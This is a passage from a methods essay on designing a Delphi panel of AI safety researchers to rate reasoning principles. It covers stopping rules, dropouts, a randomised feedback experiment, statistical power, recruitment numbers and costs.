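The study should stop when ratings are stable, whether or not panellists agree. Khodyakov and colleagues generally advise against stopping at consensus and prefer to fix the number of rounds in advance, while Nasa and colleagues object that a fixed number can limit the benefit of repeated rounds. A reasonable compromise is to set a test for stability and a maximum of four rounds. The questionnaire should keep all the principles until the end, so that agreement on any of them can fall as well as rise.

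The report should give separate results for academics and company researchers. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets for medical research, warns that pooled feedback hides differences between groups and that the final list then depends on how many people from each group took part. If a group is so small that readers could identify its members, the facilitator should merge it with another.

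Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend running two panels at once, with members assigned at random, and keeping the items that both support. A panel of 40 is too small to divide comfortably. An easier check would be to split the first-round ratings into random halves many times and see how often the same principles rank highest.

To show how dropouts affect the results, the study should report three sets of ratings: first-round ratings from everyone, first-round ratings from those who finished, and final ratings. Suppose 51 people start, and 30 of them (59%) say that breaking a certain principle should disqualify an answer. If 11 of the 21 who disagree drop out and nobody changes their mind, support rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, which is enough for consensus in many studies. Filling the gaps with dropouts' last ratings, one of the options that Khodyakov and colleagues list, would avoid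 this jump but make the panel look more stable than it was.

### Testing whether AI safety researchers follow the median

The second round can also serve as the four-group experiment proposed earlier, in which panellists see no feedback, only the median rating, only the reasons, or both. Each group should have the same mix of academics and company researchers, and everyone should see their own first-round ratings.

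The medical protocol *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)* also randomises feedback in the second round and carries all items forward to the third. A study of reasoning principles could do the same and show all participants both the median and the reasons in the third round. The study would then end as an ordinary Delphi, which should answer most objections from anyone grading it with the RAND tool.

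For each panellist, researchers would add up the distances between the first ratings and the panel's medians, then calculate what share of that total disappeared in the second round. They would do this for all four groups, including the two that never saw a median. The table shows invented results that would point to different causes.

| Main cause of change | No feedback | Median only | Reasons only | Both |
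|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Anchoring or majority pressure | 15% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 15% | 15% | 30% | 30% |

Real results would probably be a mixture. Persuasion is also harder to detect than it looks in the table, because a good objection can move people away from the median and cancel out movement toward it. Researchers should therefore ask panellists which argument changed their mind and check whether the rating moved in the direction that argument supports.

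The median-only group can't separate anchoring from majority pressure, so the study would need a fifth group whose members see one rating and know it comes from a randomly chosen colleague. If they moved toward that rating as strongly as others moved toward the median, majority pressure would be an unlikely explanation.

#### Could four groups of ten detect anything?

Forty panellists who rate 41 principles produce 1,640 ratings in a round, but the researchers can't treat these as 1,640 independent observations. Someone who follows the median on one principle will probably follow it on others, and requiring ratings to average 5 means that raising one forces the panellist to lower another. If any two changes by the same person correlate at 0.3, that person's 41 changes carry as much information as

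41 / (1 + 40 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2

independent ones. Ten panellists would then provide the equivalent of about 32 observations, not 410. The simplest solution is to calculate one score per panellist and compare the scores.

Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each group. With ten people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 33 points at the usual 5% significance level. It would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the median's 25-point effect in the table, and would probably miss the 15-point effect of reasons.

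The researchers can combine groups to compare the 20 people who saw the median with the 20 who didn't, and do the same for reasons. This lowers the detectable difference to about 23 points, provided that the median has the same effect with and without reasons. The study could then detect strong conformity but not modest persuasion, so a null result for reasons would be only weak evidence that they have no effect. Detecting a 10-point effect would require about 200 people to complete the study. An earlier trial of feedback by Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, had 311 participants in four groups, but its researchers could recruit patients as well as professionals.

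A small panel could yield more information if each panellist received different kinds of feedback on different principles. Each would see no feedback for about ten randomly chosen principles, the median for another ten, and other kinds of feedback for the rest, so panellists would serve as their own controls. If the difference between two kinds of feedback varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 35 points, 40 people could detect an average difference of about 16 points. However, feedback on one principle can affect ratings of another. For example, an argument about logical validity may also change someone's rating of coherence. Assigning the same kind of feedback to closely related principles would reduce this problem.

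### What the study would cost

If 79% of participants complete all the rounds, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues, about 51 people must start for 40 to finish. In that study, 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track (20%) completed the survey. The 2023 survey's response rate was only 11%. The table shows how many invitations different designs would need.

| Design | Must start | Invitations at 20% | Invitations at 11% |
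|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey with 40 answers | 40 | 200 | 380 |
| Three rounds, 40 finish (79%) | 51 | 255 | 480 |
| Three rounds, 40 finish (50%) | 80 | 400 | 755 |
| Three rounds, 200 finish (79%) | 254 | 1,270 | 2,395 |

The row for 50% is plausible, since Khodyakov and colleagues say that losing half of a panel or more isn't rare. It is unclear whether the 20% who "completed the survey" finished one round or all three. If they finished all three, about 200 invitations would be enough for 40 finishers. The 11% is also a rough guide because it comes from only seven replies. Public calls for volunteers would bring in more people, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If the panel kept shrinking at the same rate, a fourth round would raise the number of starters needed from 51 to about 57.

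If each round takes 45 minutes and the 11 dropouts leave after the first, panellists will spend about 98 hours filling out 131 questionnaires. Paying them $300 an hour would cost just under $30,000, although many studies pay panellists nothing.

The facilitator's work also takes time. Turoff recommends at least two people and a month or more to develop the first questionnaire. Online rounds usually stay open for one to two weeks, and Khodyakov and colleagues cite three to six weeks as enough to prepare the feedback between rounds. Three rounds would therefore take two to four months after the questionnaire is ready.

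### The case for a single survey

A single anonymous survey would prevent experts from following the group's median or dropping out between rounds, because it has only one round and no feedback. With the same 98 hours of expert time, 131 people could each answer once. If half of them thought that breaking a principle should disqualify an answer, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for a panel of 40. These margins assume that people who answer resemble those who don't, which neither design guarantees. Recruiting 131 people would also take about 655 invitations, even at a 20% response rate.

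The survey would have to report the full distribution of ratings for every principle, since a panel split evenly between 5 and 9 has the same median as a panel that agrees on 7.

A survey is suitable if the aim is to find out what AI safety researchers think now. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend Delphi for forward-looking questions that only experts can answer and for exploring disagreement on complex issues with no right answer. The importance of reasoning principles fits the second description, so their guidance doesn't rule out Delphi. But they note that Delphi requires more effort from participants than a survey, and researchers should be able to explain what the extra rounds are for.

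The best reason for more rounds is that panellists may misread a principle or overlook an argument. Interviews in a pilot study would reveal many misreadings before the survey starts, and asking panellists for written reasons would reveal others afterwards. But only a further round lets panellists respond to an argument they hadn't considered.

Researchers don't have to decide at the outset whether to run more than one round, because the first round of the protocol is itself an anonymous survey. They could specify in advance that they will continue only if the written reasons show widespread misunderstanding or contain important arguments that few panellists mentioned. If they find neither, they can publish the first-round ratings and stop.
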